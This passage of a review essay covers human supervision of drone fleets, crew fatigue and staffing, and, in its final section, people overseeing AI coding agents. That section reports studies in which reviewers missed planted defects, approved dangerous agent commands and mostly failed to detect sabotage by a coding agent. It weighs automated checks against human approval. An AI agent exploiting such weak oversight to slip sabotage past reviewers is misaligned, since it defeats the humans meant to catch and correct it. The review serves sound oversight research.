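Adaptive automation avoids this problem by letting the computer decide when to take over some of the work. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (2009), Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser tested it in a demanding simulated reconnaissance mission. Participants identified targets in images from a drone, planned routes for ground vehicles, answered messages and watched a map for changes.

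The researchers compared three arrangements. Some missions had no automation, while others had software that always helped identify targets. In the adaptive version, the same software switched on only if the operator was missing too many changes on the map. The researchers used performance on this one task as a sign of whether the operator's overall workload was too high.

Compared with no automation, both kinds of help improved awareness, reduced workload and enabled people to notice more changes. Adaptive help reduced workload and improved change detection more than constant help did, and it is one of the few designs shown to do both. But the experiment used changes on the map both to trigger the help and to measure its success, so it doesn't show that people would also notice other kinds of problem.

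The right moment to help varies between people. According to Porat and colleagues, Wilson and Russell found that automation tailored to the individual could help more than automation based on a group's average performance. A system would therefore need data on each operator, and it could still misread the situation. An operator who has stopped clicking may be overwhelmed, bored or thinking carefully, and each calls for a different response.

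Switching automation on and off can also confuse operators, a risk that Calhoun's group identified. An operator who doesn't notice the change may wait for software that is no longer working on a task, or repeat work the software has already done. A clear signal helps, but it adds another interruption at a busy moment.

### Moving between one drone and the whole fleet

FleetScape lets pilots decide when to take over. A pilot can watch the fleet on a three-dimensional model of the site, edit one drone's route, or fly one drone at a time by hand. Meanwhile, the other drones continue on their own, and they return home or hold their position if something goes seriously wrong.

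Professional pilots influenced several parts of the design. Xu and colleagues first tried the three-dimensional model as the only workspace, but the pilots also needed a stable overview. The finished system adds a flat map, a text list of each drone's status, and sounds for warnings and completed work.

When a pilot selected a drone, an early prototype automatically centred, rotated and zoomed the model, then followed that drone. Pilots could take control sooner but lost track of the wider mission. The final version zooms in more gently and marks the selected drone. The pilots' comments suggest that a display can speed up one action while weakening awareness of everything else, but this evidence doesn't come from a controlled comparison.

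The later test with six pilots compared fleets of different sizes, not FleetScape with another interface, so it shows how well pilots could manage fleets with this display but not how much the display helped. The same caution applies to the 15 technology demonstrations that a NATO research group brought together in its report on supervisory control of multiple uninhabited systems. A demonstration can show that people can use an interface, but measuring its benefit requires a comparison with an alternative.

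### What happens when attention cues are wrong

An attention cue highlights the vehicle or place that software ranks as most in need of the operator's attention. This could be very valuable, since most of the lost time in the four-drone experiment came from problems that operators hadn't noticed. Unlike the chimes that Mkrtchyan and colleagues played regardless of events, an attention cue depends on what is happening in the mission and shows the operator where to look.

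Even an accurate cue can distract people from something it doesn't mark. In *Target Cuing in Visual Search* (1999), Yeh, Wickens and Seagull had people search for military targets while a display pointed to some of them. The cues helped people find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Someone supervising a fleet could deal with every highlighted drone and miss a more serious fault that the software hadn't recognized.

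False alarms waste time and teach people to respond slowly or not at all. When faults are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones even if the software is fairly accurate. A good questionnaire can overstate how many crew members have PTSD for the same reason. Reducing false alarms usually means missing more faults, so the designer has to decide which error is worse.

*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined results from 20 studies to estimate how reliable such aids need to be. When reliability was below about 70 percent, people did worse with the automation than without it. Reliability mattered more under a high workload, probably because busy people depended on the aid to keep up with their other tasks. The threshold is an average across different tasks, so an aid that is right 75 percent of the time may still be harmful in a particular job.

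### Saving work and catching errors

An interface can reduce workload and improve error detection at once, as adaptive help did. Porat's marked values also shortened each check and made most faults obvious within seconds. The explanations tested by Mercado and colleagues helped people reject bad plans but didn't reduce their workload. Plays and longer request intervals save work, but the main experiments on them didn't measure whether people caught more of the machines' mistakes. An organization that adopts them to enlarge its fleets could use up the time saved without improving oversight.

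| Design | Benefit measured | Cost measured or observed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays combined with individual control | More missions completed, and in less time | Effort returned when robots in a group needed individual help | Moderate for giving commands, weak for catching errors |
| Marked values for all drones on one screen | Most faults noticed in about 5 seconds, and faster checks | No improvement in finding causes or route errors | Moderate: a large effect, but only five operators and a fixed order |
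| Timelines | Fewer attacks on cancelled targets than with a text schedule, but not significantly | Added warnings about future clashes drew attention from current problems | Weak: three people per group |
| Reasons, forecasts and uncertainty | Better acceptance of good plans and rejection of bad ones | No measurable increase in workload or response time | Moderate: a controlled experiment, but with frequent errors |
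| Longer intervals between requests for approval | Lower workload and better performance than with very frequent requests | Operators often didn't wait the full 120 seconds | Moderate: two experiments, both in the same simulator |
| Adjustable request intervals | Similar workload at all starting intervals | No overall gain in performance, and defaults influenced people's choices | Weak: no comparison group with fixed requests |
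| Adaptive help | Lower workload and more changes noticed | Not clearly measured, though changing modes can confuse operators | Moderate: a controlled simulator experiment |
| Attention cues | Expected targets found more easily | Unexpected targets missed, and worse results than no aid when reliability was low | Fairly strong, but mostly from other tasks |
| FleetScape's three-dimensional model with supporting views | Pilots maintained awareness of 5 to 10 drones | Higher workload and more reactive supervision with larger fleets | Weak: six pilots and no alternative interface |

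## Which staffing arrangements helped?

A better interface can reduce the work in a shift, but it can't make up for too little sleep or too few days off. One Predator squadron redesigned its shift rota to reduce fatigue, but its crews stayed as tired as before, probably because it had little more than half the crews it needed. Experiments suggest that overlapping handovers, divided roles and spare capacity help, but there is hardly any evidence on whether staffing reforms made real crews less tired or more accurate.

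### A new rota that left crews just as tired

After the 2005 study at Nellis found widespread fatigue, the squadron changed its rota. Pilots had been changing shifts every week, which gave their body clocks little time to adjust. Under the new rota, they changed shifts once a month. The squadron also replaced its cycle of five days on, one off, five on and three off with six days on and three off.

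In *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System*, Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues (2008) surveyed 66 of the squadron's pilots and sensor operators in December 2006, expecting them to be less tired than in the earlier survey. The crews' average fatigue scores were essentially unchanged and were worse than those of AWACS crews on all six scales. The paper reports no difference in concentration between the two years in its results section, but states in its discussion that concentration had worsened.

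Nearly half the crew members scored above 10 out of 24 on the Epworth Sleepiness Scale, which measures how likely someone is to doze off in everyday situations such as reading or sitting in traffic. The researchers considered a score above 10 a concern for performance and safety. Of the 66 crew members, 27 (41 percent) reported a moderate or high chance of falling asleep during boring periods in the control station.

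The new rota didn't provide much more rest. Time off rose from 4 days in 14 to 3 days in 9, or about 17 extra days a year. Sensor operators had changed shifts only every three months, so if the monthly rota applied to them too, they now rotated more often.

To look for a better rota, Tvaryanas and colleagues used software that predicts how well people will perform from their sleep and the time of day. They simulated four rotas for 180 days each:

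- Monthly rotation, the squadron's existing rota, did as well as any other.
- Permanent night shifts did equally well, provided people kept sleeping during the day on their days off.
- Permanent night shifts did worse if people went back to sleeping at night on their days off.
- Changing shift every two days also did worse.

About 40 percent of the crew members said they rarely or never slept at the same times on days off as on workdays, so permanent nights would have suited many of them badly. The software also did not account for the fact that daylight makes it harder to adapt to night work.

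All four simulated rotas had six days of work followed by three days off, because the squadron couldn't spare people for longer. It had 6.8 crews for each control station, while Air Combat Command, the Air Force's main combat organization, required 12. The simulation therefore shows that rearranging the same shifts would have helped little, but it doesn't show how much an extra day off would have helped. The researchers concluded that the root problem was too few people to allow recovery. This is the most plausible explanation, but they had no fully staffed squadron to test it on.

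The survey is also weak evidence about the rota. No similar squadron kept the old rota for comparison, so a heavier workload in 2006 could have hidden a benefit. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't track individuals from one year to the next. Respondents had worked shifts for only 12 months on average, so many had probably never worked the old rota. The squadron had also adopted only some of the recommended scheduling practices, because of staffing limits and crew preferences. A better rota might still help a squadron with enough people to use it.

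### Why one patrol needs about ten crews

Keeping one control station running all week takes 21 eight-hour shifts. If each crew works five shifts a week, that requires 4.2 crews, but this leaves no time for anything except flying. Some illustrative allowances show how quickly the number grows:

| Added allowance | Crews needed |
|---|---|
| None: five flying shifts a week, all year | 4.2 |
| Eight weeks a year for leave, courses and illness | 5.0 |
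| One shift in five for training and paperwork | 6.2 |
| Two hours of each flying shift for briefings, handovers and breaks | 8.3 |

The Air Force's own figure is higher. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2014), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the Air Force calculated that it needed ten pilots to keep one Predator patrol going for 24 hours, and it used the same figure for the Reaper. A 2008 staffing study had recommended nine, but it left out launching and landing the aircraft, safety evaluations and some administrative work. Air Force officials told GAO that even ten was probably too few.

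A short-staffed squadron can compensate by lengthening shifts. With 12-hour shifts, there are only 14 to fill each week, so the basic requirement falls from 4.2 crews to 2.8. Fewer crews are enough because each person works 60 hours a week instead of 40. The understaffed squadron that Scheiman and colleagues studied had done this, and its crews reported the most fatigue on their fourth 12-hour shift in a row.

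### Did hiring more people end the shortage?

In December 2013 the Air Force had 1,366 drone pilots, about 85 percent of the 1,600 it said it needed for 65 patrols. It had met growing demand partly by moving instructors from the training unit to fly missions, which reduced the supply of new pilots.

In November 2015 the Air Force set a minimum of ten crews per patrol, and in 2017 it issued a new staffing standard that also counted support staff, according to follow-up notes on GAO's *Air Force* (2014). GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2017) describes the Air Force's plan to ease the shortage, which included moving some work to Air National Guard units. In January 2017 the Air Force approved a "combat-to-dwell" policy, under which units would alternate between combat and periods for training and leave.

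GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) shows how little these measures had narrowed the gap by 2019:

| Active-duty crew | Funded posts | People assigned | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots, August 2015 | 1,168 | 908 | 22% |
| Pilots, September 2019 | 1,652 | 1,320 | 20% |
| Sensor operators, September 2019 | 1,277 | 919 | 28% |

The number of assigned pilots rose by 45 percent in four years, but the number of posts rose almost as fast. The Air Force was adding posts partly to make the breaks from combat possible, so working conditions may have improved somewhat despite the similar percentages. The shortfall of sensor operators had clearly grown, from less than 10 percent in 2016.

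Training remained a bottleneck. In September 2019, the main training unit had filled 75 percent of its pilot instructor posts and 58 percent of its sensor operator instructor posts. Even full staffing would have been too little, because the Air Force had set the number of posts for a 49-day course that had since grown to 83 days. To cope, it temporarily cut about 15 percent of the training.

Bonuses may have helped the Air Force keep sensor operators. The share who reenlisted after their first term rose from 42 percent in 2017 to 64 percent in the first part of 2019, after new bonuses began. Other reforms under way in the same period may also have contributed.

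One initiative was supposed to let crews stay on the same shift for four to six months. The Air Force listed it as complete, but squadrons at the three bases GAO visited still changed shift every five to eight weeks. "Complete" could mean only that the office in charge had passed the task to another office. In 12 of GAO's 14 focus groups with pilots and sensor operators, participants said it was hard to get enough sleep.

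The shortage had eased by 2024. GAO reviewed Air Force documents in June of that year and confirmed that the combat-to-dwell policy was in place. Officials said they had enough people because of "reduced requirements" for crews and "high retention". GAO's notes don't include measurements of crews' sleep or fatigue under the policy.

### What handovers relieve and what they cost

Even a fully staffed squadron must decide how often to replace the person at the controls. Tvaryanas (2006), in *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control*, reviewed the evidence and suggested replacing operators after six to ten hours, because people on 12-hour shifts were more tired and performed worse than those on shorter ones. The vigilance researcher Joel Warm recommended limiting continuous watching to less than four hours. In a US Army experiment, drone operators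 became worse at detecting targets and reacted more slowly at night during flights of 8 to 10 hours, but not during three-hour flights.

After a handover, the new crew starts with less awareness of the situation. In one study of air traffic control, errors were most frequent in the first 15 minutes after a controller took over, and nearly half occurred within the first 30. The second figure is weak evidence of a handover effect if controllers usually work for an hour at a time, because about half of their errors would then fall in the first 30 minutes by chance. But Predator accidents involving operator error also tended to happen early in a shift, which adds some support for the effect.

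Shorter turns reduce fatigue but require more handovers, each followed by a risky period. Three-hour turns require eight handovers a day, compared with three for eight-hour shifts. If awareness is poor for 15 minutes after each handover, that adds up to two hours a day instead of 45 minutes.

Overlapping shifts can reduce the drop in performance after a handover. In a 1959 experiment on air traffic control, the drop was about half as large if the incoming controller had first shared control with the outgoing one, or had watched the display and listened in. With three handovers a day, 15 minutes of overlap adds 45 minutes of crew time, or about 3 percent. Shifts at Nellis overlapped by half an hour, which was long enough for this, although briefings may have used up the time.

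Some accidents happened because the control station taking over the aircraft had the wrong settings. Even an incoming crew that fully understood the mission could make this mistake, so the crews at both stations need to compare settings before the transfer.

Changing a whole crew at once also breaks up a working team. Tvaryanas cites an experiment in which new three-person drone teams generally needed four 40-minute missions to reach their best performance. Replacing the pilot and sensor operator at different times would keep one informed person in the station. This seems sensible, but it would add handovers, and researchers would need to test whether the benefit outweighs the interruptions.

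### Should operators specialize?

Good experimental evidence supports having different people fly the aircraft and run the camera. When Army researchers tried a control station that let one person do both, operators concentrated on targets and lost track of the aircraft. In two other experiments, people analysing a target neglected their other tasks, even with more automation or sound cues.

The Air Force also tested a Predator station in which one pilot looked after four aircraft while four sensor operators each ran one aircraft's cameras. This would need five people at a time instead of eight. Feedback from the tests suggested that fast-changing missions might need a second pilot, which would reduce the saving from three people to two. The aircraft share piloting, which is mostly automatic, but one person still watches each video feed.

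In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo compared 16 people who supervised simulated robots alone with 32 who worked in pairs, each pair sharing a fleet. Some fleets had six robots that searched buildings for bombs, and others also had eight that cleared mines. Either member of a pair could command any robot, and the two communicated by text chat.

A second person added little to the number of bombs or mines found in the first 20 minutes. With only the bomb-searching robots, people working alone found an average of 5 bombs and pairs found about 7. With both kinds of robot, people working alone found 28 mines and pairs found 30.5. The task itself limited how much more staff could help, because there were only five buildings to search and the mines left after people had cleared those near the entrances were harder to find.

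A second person made the job easier. With both kinds of robot, each member of a pair answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander than someone working alone, and felt 27 percent less time pressure. A manager who counted only the mines found would see almost no benefit from paying a second person, even though the pair had more attention left for an unexpected problem.

Many pairs divided the work without being told to. The partner who found more mines averaged 26 and the other 4. Pairs tended to find more mines when there was a larger difference in how many mine-clearing robots each partner used, with a correlation of 0.89. This doesn't prove that specializing caused the better results. The researchers used that difference to measure specialization, so a pair that used few of these robots couldn't score highly on it. The pairs also chose their own roles, and the better organized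 ones may have been better at everything. Specialization made no measurable difference to finding bombs.

Tvaryanas proposes another kind of specialist, an emergency team that takes over a malfunctioning drone. Such a team could practise rare failures that an ordinary operator might never see, and the regular operator could return to supervising the rest of the fleet. But the team would have to take over when the situation was changing fast and a loss of awareness was most dangerous.

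### Fixed fleets or a shared pool?

Two operators can each have their own vehicles, or both can answer calls from one larger fleet. Whetten and colleagues used a shared fleet but didn't compare it with fixed assignment. Queueing theory suggests when each would work better.

Suppose each operator is busy 70 percent of the time with jobs that average two minutes. With separate fleets, a vehicle waits an average of 4.7 minutes for help, and one operator may have a queue while the other is idle. If both operators serve a single queue, the average wait in the simplest model is the job length multiplied by u²/(1 − u²), where u is utilization:

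2 × 0.49/0.51 = 1.9 minutes

The calculation assumes that either operator can help any vehicle equally fast. If operators need an extra half-minute per job to understand a vehicle they haven't been following, the average job takes 2.5 minutes and utilization rises from 70 to 87.5 percent. The average wait is then 8.2 minutes, much longer than with separate fleets. In this example, sharing the vehicles loses its advantage once the extra time reaches about 20 seconds per job.

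A shared pool therefore suits problems that an operator can understand at a glance, such as a blocked robot. Fixed assignment is better when the history matters, as it does for a sensor operator who has followed the same truck since dawn. A compromise is to give each operator a fleet but let them hand off a vehicle when they are overloaded. Tvaryanas suggests this for drones, based on how air traffic controllers call in help.

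Operators who share a fleet also need a clear rule about who is in charge. The robots in the experiment obeyed the latest command, so one partner could unknowingly cancel the other's instructions. Each partner may also assume that the other has noticed a problem.

### How much spare capacity is useful?

Whetten and colleagues used a simulation to explore whether operators should supervise fewer robots than they can handle. In their model, a robot's performance steadily rises while someone helps it and falls while it works alone. An operator with as many robots as they can handle returns to each one only when its performance has fallen to the minimum, while an operator with spare time can return earlier and raise its performance further.

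With settings that gave a maximum fan-out of ten robots, total performance was highest when the operator had five, which left 50 percent spare capacity. The researchers also compared one fully loaded operator with ten robots to two operators with five each. The pair did better even after losing 20 percent of their performance to communicating.

However, the model's settings strongly favour spare capacity. A fully loaded operator stops helping each robot when it reaches a tenth of its possible performance, so extra attention can improve the result a great deal. Real vehicles that already work well would gain less. Whetten and colleagues acknowledge that the best amount of spare capacity depends on their assumptions, so the simulation doesn't justify a general rule of 50 percent.

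Some spare capacity is still worthwhile, because it keeps queues short and leaves operators with attention for unexpected problems.

### How many delivery drones may one person supervise?

Under Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's general rules for small drones, one person may pilot only one drone at a time unless the agency grants a waiver. Delivery companies that want each pilot to supervise several drones have therefore needed approval for each operation. In August 2025 the agency proposed replacing much of this case-by-case process with Part 108, standing rules for flights beyond the operator's sight.

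A single national limit would be simple to enforce but would ignore how often the drones need help. Approving each operation separately lets the regulator consider that and who will take over when a pilot is overloaded. But an approval based on a well-staffed trial may not reflect an ordinary night shift with two people absent.

### Do breaks and embedded psychologists help?

Breaks have better support than most other remedies for fatigue, although much of the evidence comes from other jobs. Tvaryanas notes that breaks may work mainly by relieving boredom. If so, a short period of different work might help as much as a rest, but neither would make up for lost sleep. Someone else has to watch the aircraft during a break, so breaks depend on having enough staff.

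Naps are harder to judge from surveys. In the 2006 resurvey, people who napped on duty were more likely to score above the sleepiness threshold. The researchers sensibly interpreted napping as a sign of tiredness rather than a cause of it. They recommended places to nap before driving home and brighter light in the control stations at night, but didn't test either. In the later 12-hour squadron, about three-quarters of crew members used blue light to stay alert, but more than half of those who rated it said it had little or no effect.

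The Air Force has also placed psychologists, chaplains and medical staff with drone units. Scheiman and colleagues recommend a psychologist who has the security clearance to discuss missions and who meets crews within one or two days of a traumatic strike, then again after two weeks and two months. This could reach people who avoid ordinary clinics because they fear for their careers. The squadron the researchers visited already had such a psychologist, and its crews were still exhausted. Counselling can't shorten a 12-hour shift, but the crews might have been worse off without it.

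Crews' access to support has been uneven. When GAO visited Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in August 2019, a psychologist's post had been vacant for nine months. At another base, medical staff and a chaplain lacked the clearance to enter the crews' secure workplace. Of the 105 crew members who answered GAO's questionnaire, 66 said the Air Force hadn't assessed their stress and fatigue from the job.

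Neither GAO nor Scheiman and colleagues measured whether embedded staff reduced distress, burnout or mistakes. The Air Force could find out by placing embedded staff in some squadrons a year before others and comparing the crews' sleep, symptoms and errors. It would need to keep other staffing similar across the squadrons, because if one gained a psychologist and ten more crews in the same year, the Air Force couldn't tell which had helped.

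## What has been measured when people supervise AI agents?

Nearly all the direct evidence on people who supervise AI agents is from 2026, and it consists mainly of short experiments, one company's usage logs and surveys in which workers describe their own habits and fatigue. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) hid defects in a coding agent's work. Programmers fixed only 28 of 71 and were usually confident about the code they had got wrong.

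### Defects that pass the tests

The 36 participants were each given six short programming tasks to do with an agent that wrote code directly into their file. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand in each task, and the researchers had told them that passing didn't guarantee the code was correct. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which the checks didn't catch. For example, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

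One participant did nothing on a final task, which left 71 silent defects. The researchers traced how far people got with each:

| How far people got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond what was required | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more by other routes, such as reading the code directly.

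Most of those who missed a defect had therefore done some checking. In 23 cases the checking was generic, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own code. Neither would necessarily have exposed the billing error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. In 34 of the 43 failures, the person never produced any evidence of the defect. In five more, the person misread the evidence, and in the last four, the person recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

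People's confidence was almost useless as a warning sign, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79 percent of the defects they failed to fix. Time was more informative, as they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the difference must be the time it takes to fix something.

Eye movements and heart rate, recorded by smart glasses and a watch, did not reliably distinguish successes from failures, but typing did. People spent 62 percent of the time not typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43 percent when they missed it. When they succeeded, they probably spent the extra time reading or thinking, so software that treats a pause in typing as inattention could interrupt the most careful supervisors.

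More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### Does scrutiny fade with repeated work?

Dissanayake and colleagues had first interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described checking the system's work at the start and then becoming "mindless" once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another said a citation of an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it".

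The experiment offers some support for this pattern. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly restores scrutiny and that a single success can end it.

If the effect of a visible failure simply wore off, people should return to fixing about 39 percent of the silent defects, the rate among people who hadn't yet met a visible failure in that round. Instead, the rate dropped to 9 percent. The group with a correct task in between had only six people, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 percent. Adjusting for difficulty didn't remove the difference between the two groups, but the researchers call it only suggestive.

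People fixed 28 percent of the defects in the first round of three tasks and 51 percent in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. This feedback was the closest thing to an intervention, since the experiment didn't test any warning or new interface. People did extra checks about as often in both rounds (92 and 91 percent of tasks), but they recognized the defect much more often in the second. Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

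Everyone saw the results, so either practice or feedback could explain the improvement. One participant also began to suspect "a trap in the questions". A programmer at work rarely gets marks after every third task, and may not learn for months that something was wrong.

### Approving commands one by one

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an agent's actions, such as opening a file or installing software, may have effects that never appear in the finished code. Checking the code isn't enough to catch these effects, so many agents ask permission before acting.

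Anthropic tested how well people supervise an AI agent by approving or refusing its permission requests. The 1,053 paid testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

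The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The drop resembles the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. If the people who reached 50 requests were those who clicked fastest, part of the difference between the groups existed from the start.

Anthropic was comparing its own product with the alternative, shortly before making that product the default. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, who might check commands more carefully. But these weaknesses can't easily explain so large a gap. The reviewers would also have added almost nothing as a second layer on top of the software. They refused only six commands that the automated check had let through, so requiring approval from both would have stopped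 943 commands instead of 937, or 89.6 percent instead of 89.0.

The comparison covers only dangerous commands. To judge the automated check, a buyer would also need to know how often it blocks harmless ones.

Warnings may help people catch sabotage, but not enough. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment, in which 94 percent of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even with an explicit warning on the screen, 56 percent accepted the malicious code. Developers most often failed because they hardly reviewed the code.

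### What the usage logs record

Usage logs cover far more people than any experiment, and those people are doing their own work. In Anthropic's logs from late 2025 and early 2026, experienced users of Claude Code interrupted a larger share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) than beginners did. But if experienced users' turns are also longer, they may step in less often per hour. For example, a user who interrupts 5 percent of one-minute turns steps in once every 20 minutes of the agent's work, while a user who interrupts 9 percent of four-minute turns steps in about once every 44 minutes.

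The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* later reported that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions when the automated check replaces approvals.

Anthropic's own model classified a sample of 500,000 user interruptions. In 32 percent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 percent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many interruptions therefore steer the work and have little to do with preventing harm. The agent also stops by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses bring the person back without requiring constant attention, but only when the agent has some sign that it may be wrong.

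People were less involved in harder tasks. On Anthropic's service for software developers, people had some involvement in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Long tasks have more steps, so approving each one is impractical.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3 percent of its permission requests for individual commands, probably because a plan gives them something worth reading. However, someone may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39 percent isn't a rate of caught errors. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off entirely.

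One analysis of the logs measured harm. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This result agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

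### Several agents at once

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people in their own research organization at Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents in parallel. The most common number of agents was three, and the most anyone had run in their usual setup was eight, although one person also sent small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud. Participants typically started a second agent to fill the time while they waited for the first. One participant, who runs five or six, described the result as "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

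The researchers then built ParallelPilot, which helps plan tasks that depend on one another and has a dashboard showing which agents are working, finished or waiting. Sixteen developers from the company each worked on six small tasks with it and six others without it, in varying order, with up to 20 minutes for each set. In both cases they chose how many agents to run.

| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
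|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Participants completed 63 percent more tasks per minute with the tool and found it much easier to see which agents needed them. The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant, though with 16 participants, a moderate improvement could have gone undetected. The contrast with the large gains elsewhere makes sense, because a dashboard can show that an agent has finished without making it any easier to tell whether the work is right.

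The 63 percent figure doesn't measure errors. Neither condition required anyone to review code, and the researchers checked only that the finished code contained the changes people had reported. Since participants decided how many agents to run, the experiment also can't show how one person's judgement changes as the number rises. Long and colleagues cite a six-week trial of three research agents working at once, in which users struggled to manage "overwhelming information". That trial was longer, but it tested only one fleet size.

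*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) studied how 17 developers oversee agents. Some relied on passing tests as evidence that unfamiliar code was correct, the same shortcut that led the programmers in the laboratory to miss the defects. Twelve of the 17 worked at one company, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks, so watching an agent live was optional. Tired developers with long-running agents may behave quite differently.

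### Tired supervisors

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, surveyed 1,488 US workers for Boston Consulting Group. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, people whose AI work needed a lot of oversight reported 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload. Some described a "fog" or "buzzing" and had to leave their computers for a while.

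The survey used "oversight" broadly, so these percentages describe how closely people have to check AI output, whether or not it came from an agent. In Rogelberg's example, interpreting text from a language model counts as high oversight, while letting an agent complete administrative tasks counts as low. The survey also measured people only once, so it can't establish that checking causes fatigue. Demanding jobs may both require more checking and tire people out for other reasons.

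Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14 percent of people who used AI said they had ever experienced this kind of mental fatigue. A single episode was enough for a yes, so the figure isn't comparable with a burnout questionnaire that counts weekly exhaustion. Workers who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. Among people with brain fry, 34 percent intended to leave their employer, compared with 25 percent of the rest. Brain fry was less common where managers provided training and support, though well-run companies may differ in other ways too.

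Rogelberg also describes an eight-month study of a technology company with 200 employees, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. AI tools increased people's workload, which led to more burnout. The study is closer to the evidence on drone crews because it followed people at work for months, but it covered AI tools in general.

Months of use affect people's caution differently. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice. Among those who answered both times, work had shifted towards verification. One said they had fact-checked much more six months earlier, while another said they now spent more time asking whether the code was correct, secure and maintainable.

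Self-reports can miss mental load, which researchers can also measure with a second task. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people read code with or without AI help while responding to a separate signal. Their reactions were 11.2 percent slower with AI, and the extra load persisted during a later quiz without the AI. Reading code with an assistant is only one part of supervising an agent, but the result gives reason to doubt that AI help leaves a supervisor fresher for the next decision.

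### Arguments that outrun the data

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal, approve the agent's actions and foresee the consequences, while the agent produces more text than anyone can read. People cope by approving out of habit. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the skills and the knowledge of the situation needed to catch mistakes. If companies train new models on these careless approvals, the models may learn from poor oversight.

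The paper reviews earlier research and presents no new data. It argues for a position and lists remedies, such as deliberate pauses, rotating supervisors and keeping their skills in practice. Parts of the argument have good support. The Anthropic experiment shows that people approve commands they should refuse, and the low success of beginners in *Looks Fine to Me* shows that skill matters. The claim that supervising agents erodes skill over time is much less certain. Frequent users of agents did no worse than others at finding silent defects. This gives no sign of a fast decline, but the comparison was small and relied on self-reported experience, so it can't rule out a slow one.

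A milder explanation is that people check less because checking usually finds nothing. If so, supervisors might still have the skill and use it when a task seems important, as several participants told Dissanayake and colleagues they did. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to test the same supervisors' unaided skills before and after months of work with agents.

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) is about cognitive load from outside the task. Its example is a sailor on a submarine who handles weapon systems and also reviews an AI system's alerts about cyberattacks on nearly a thousand connected devices. The usual approach is to send the riskiest alerts to a person, which assumes that the person always has the same amount of attention to give.

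Under one proposal, a system would estimate the sailor's workload from data the submarine already records. More than 15 nearby vessels, three manoeuvres in an hour or a torpedo in the water would each count as high load. The system would then handle an alert alone, ask the sailor to check its riskiest step, ask for a full review or, if there is a connection, pass the alert to a team on shore. It would estimate the risk of a cyberattack separately, so that a serious alert wouldn't be missed at a busy moment.

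This paper has no new data on reviewers either. Conklin and colleagues call their central claim "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result" and say the thresholds need calibration. They also recognize that sending fewer alerts to a busy sailor could encourage rubber-stamping, so they would keep a record of every hidden alert and make people review a sample.

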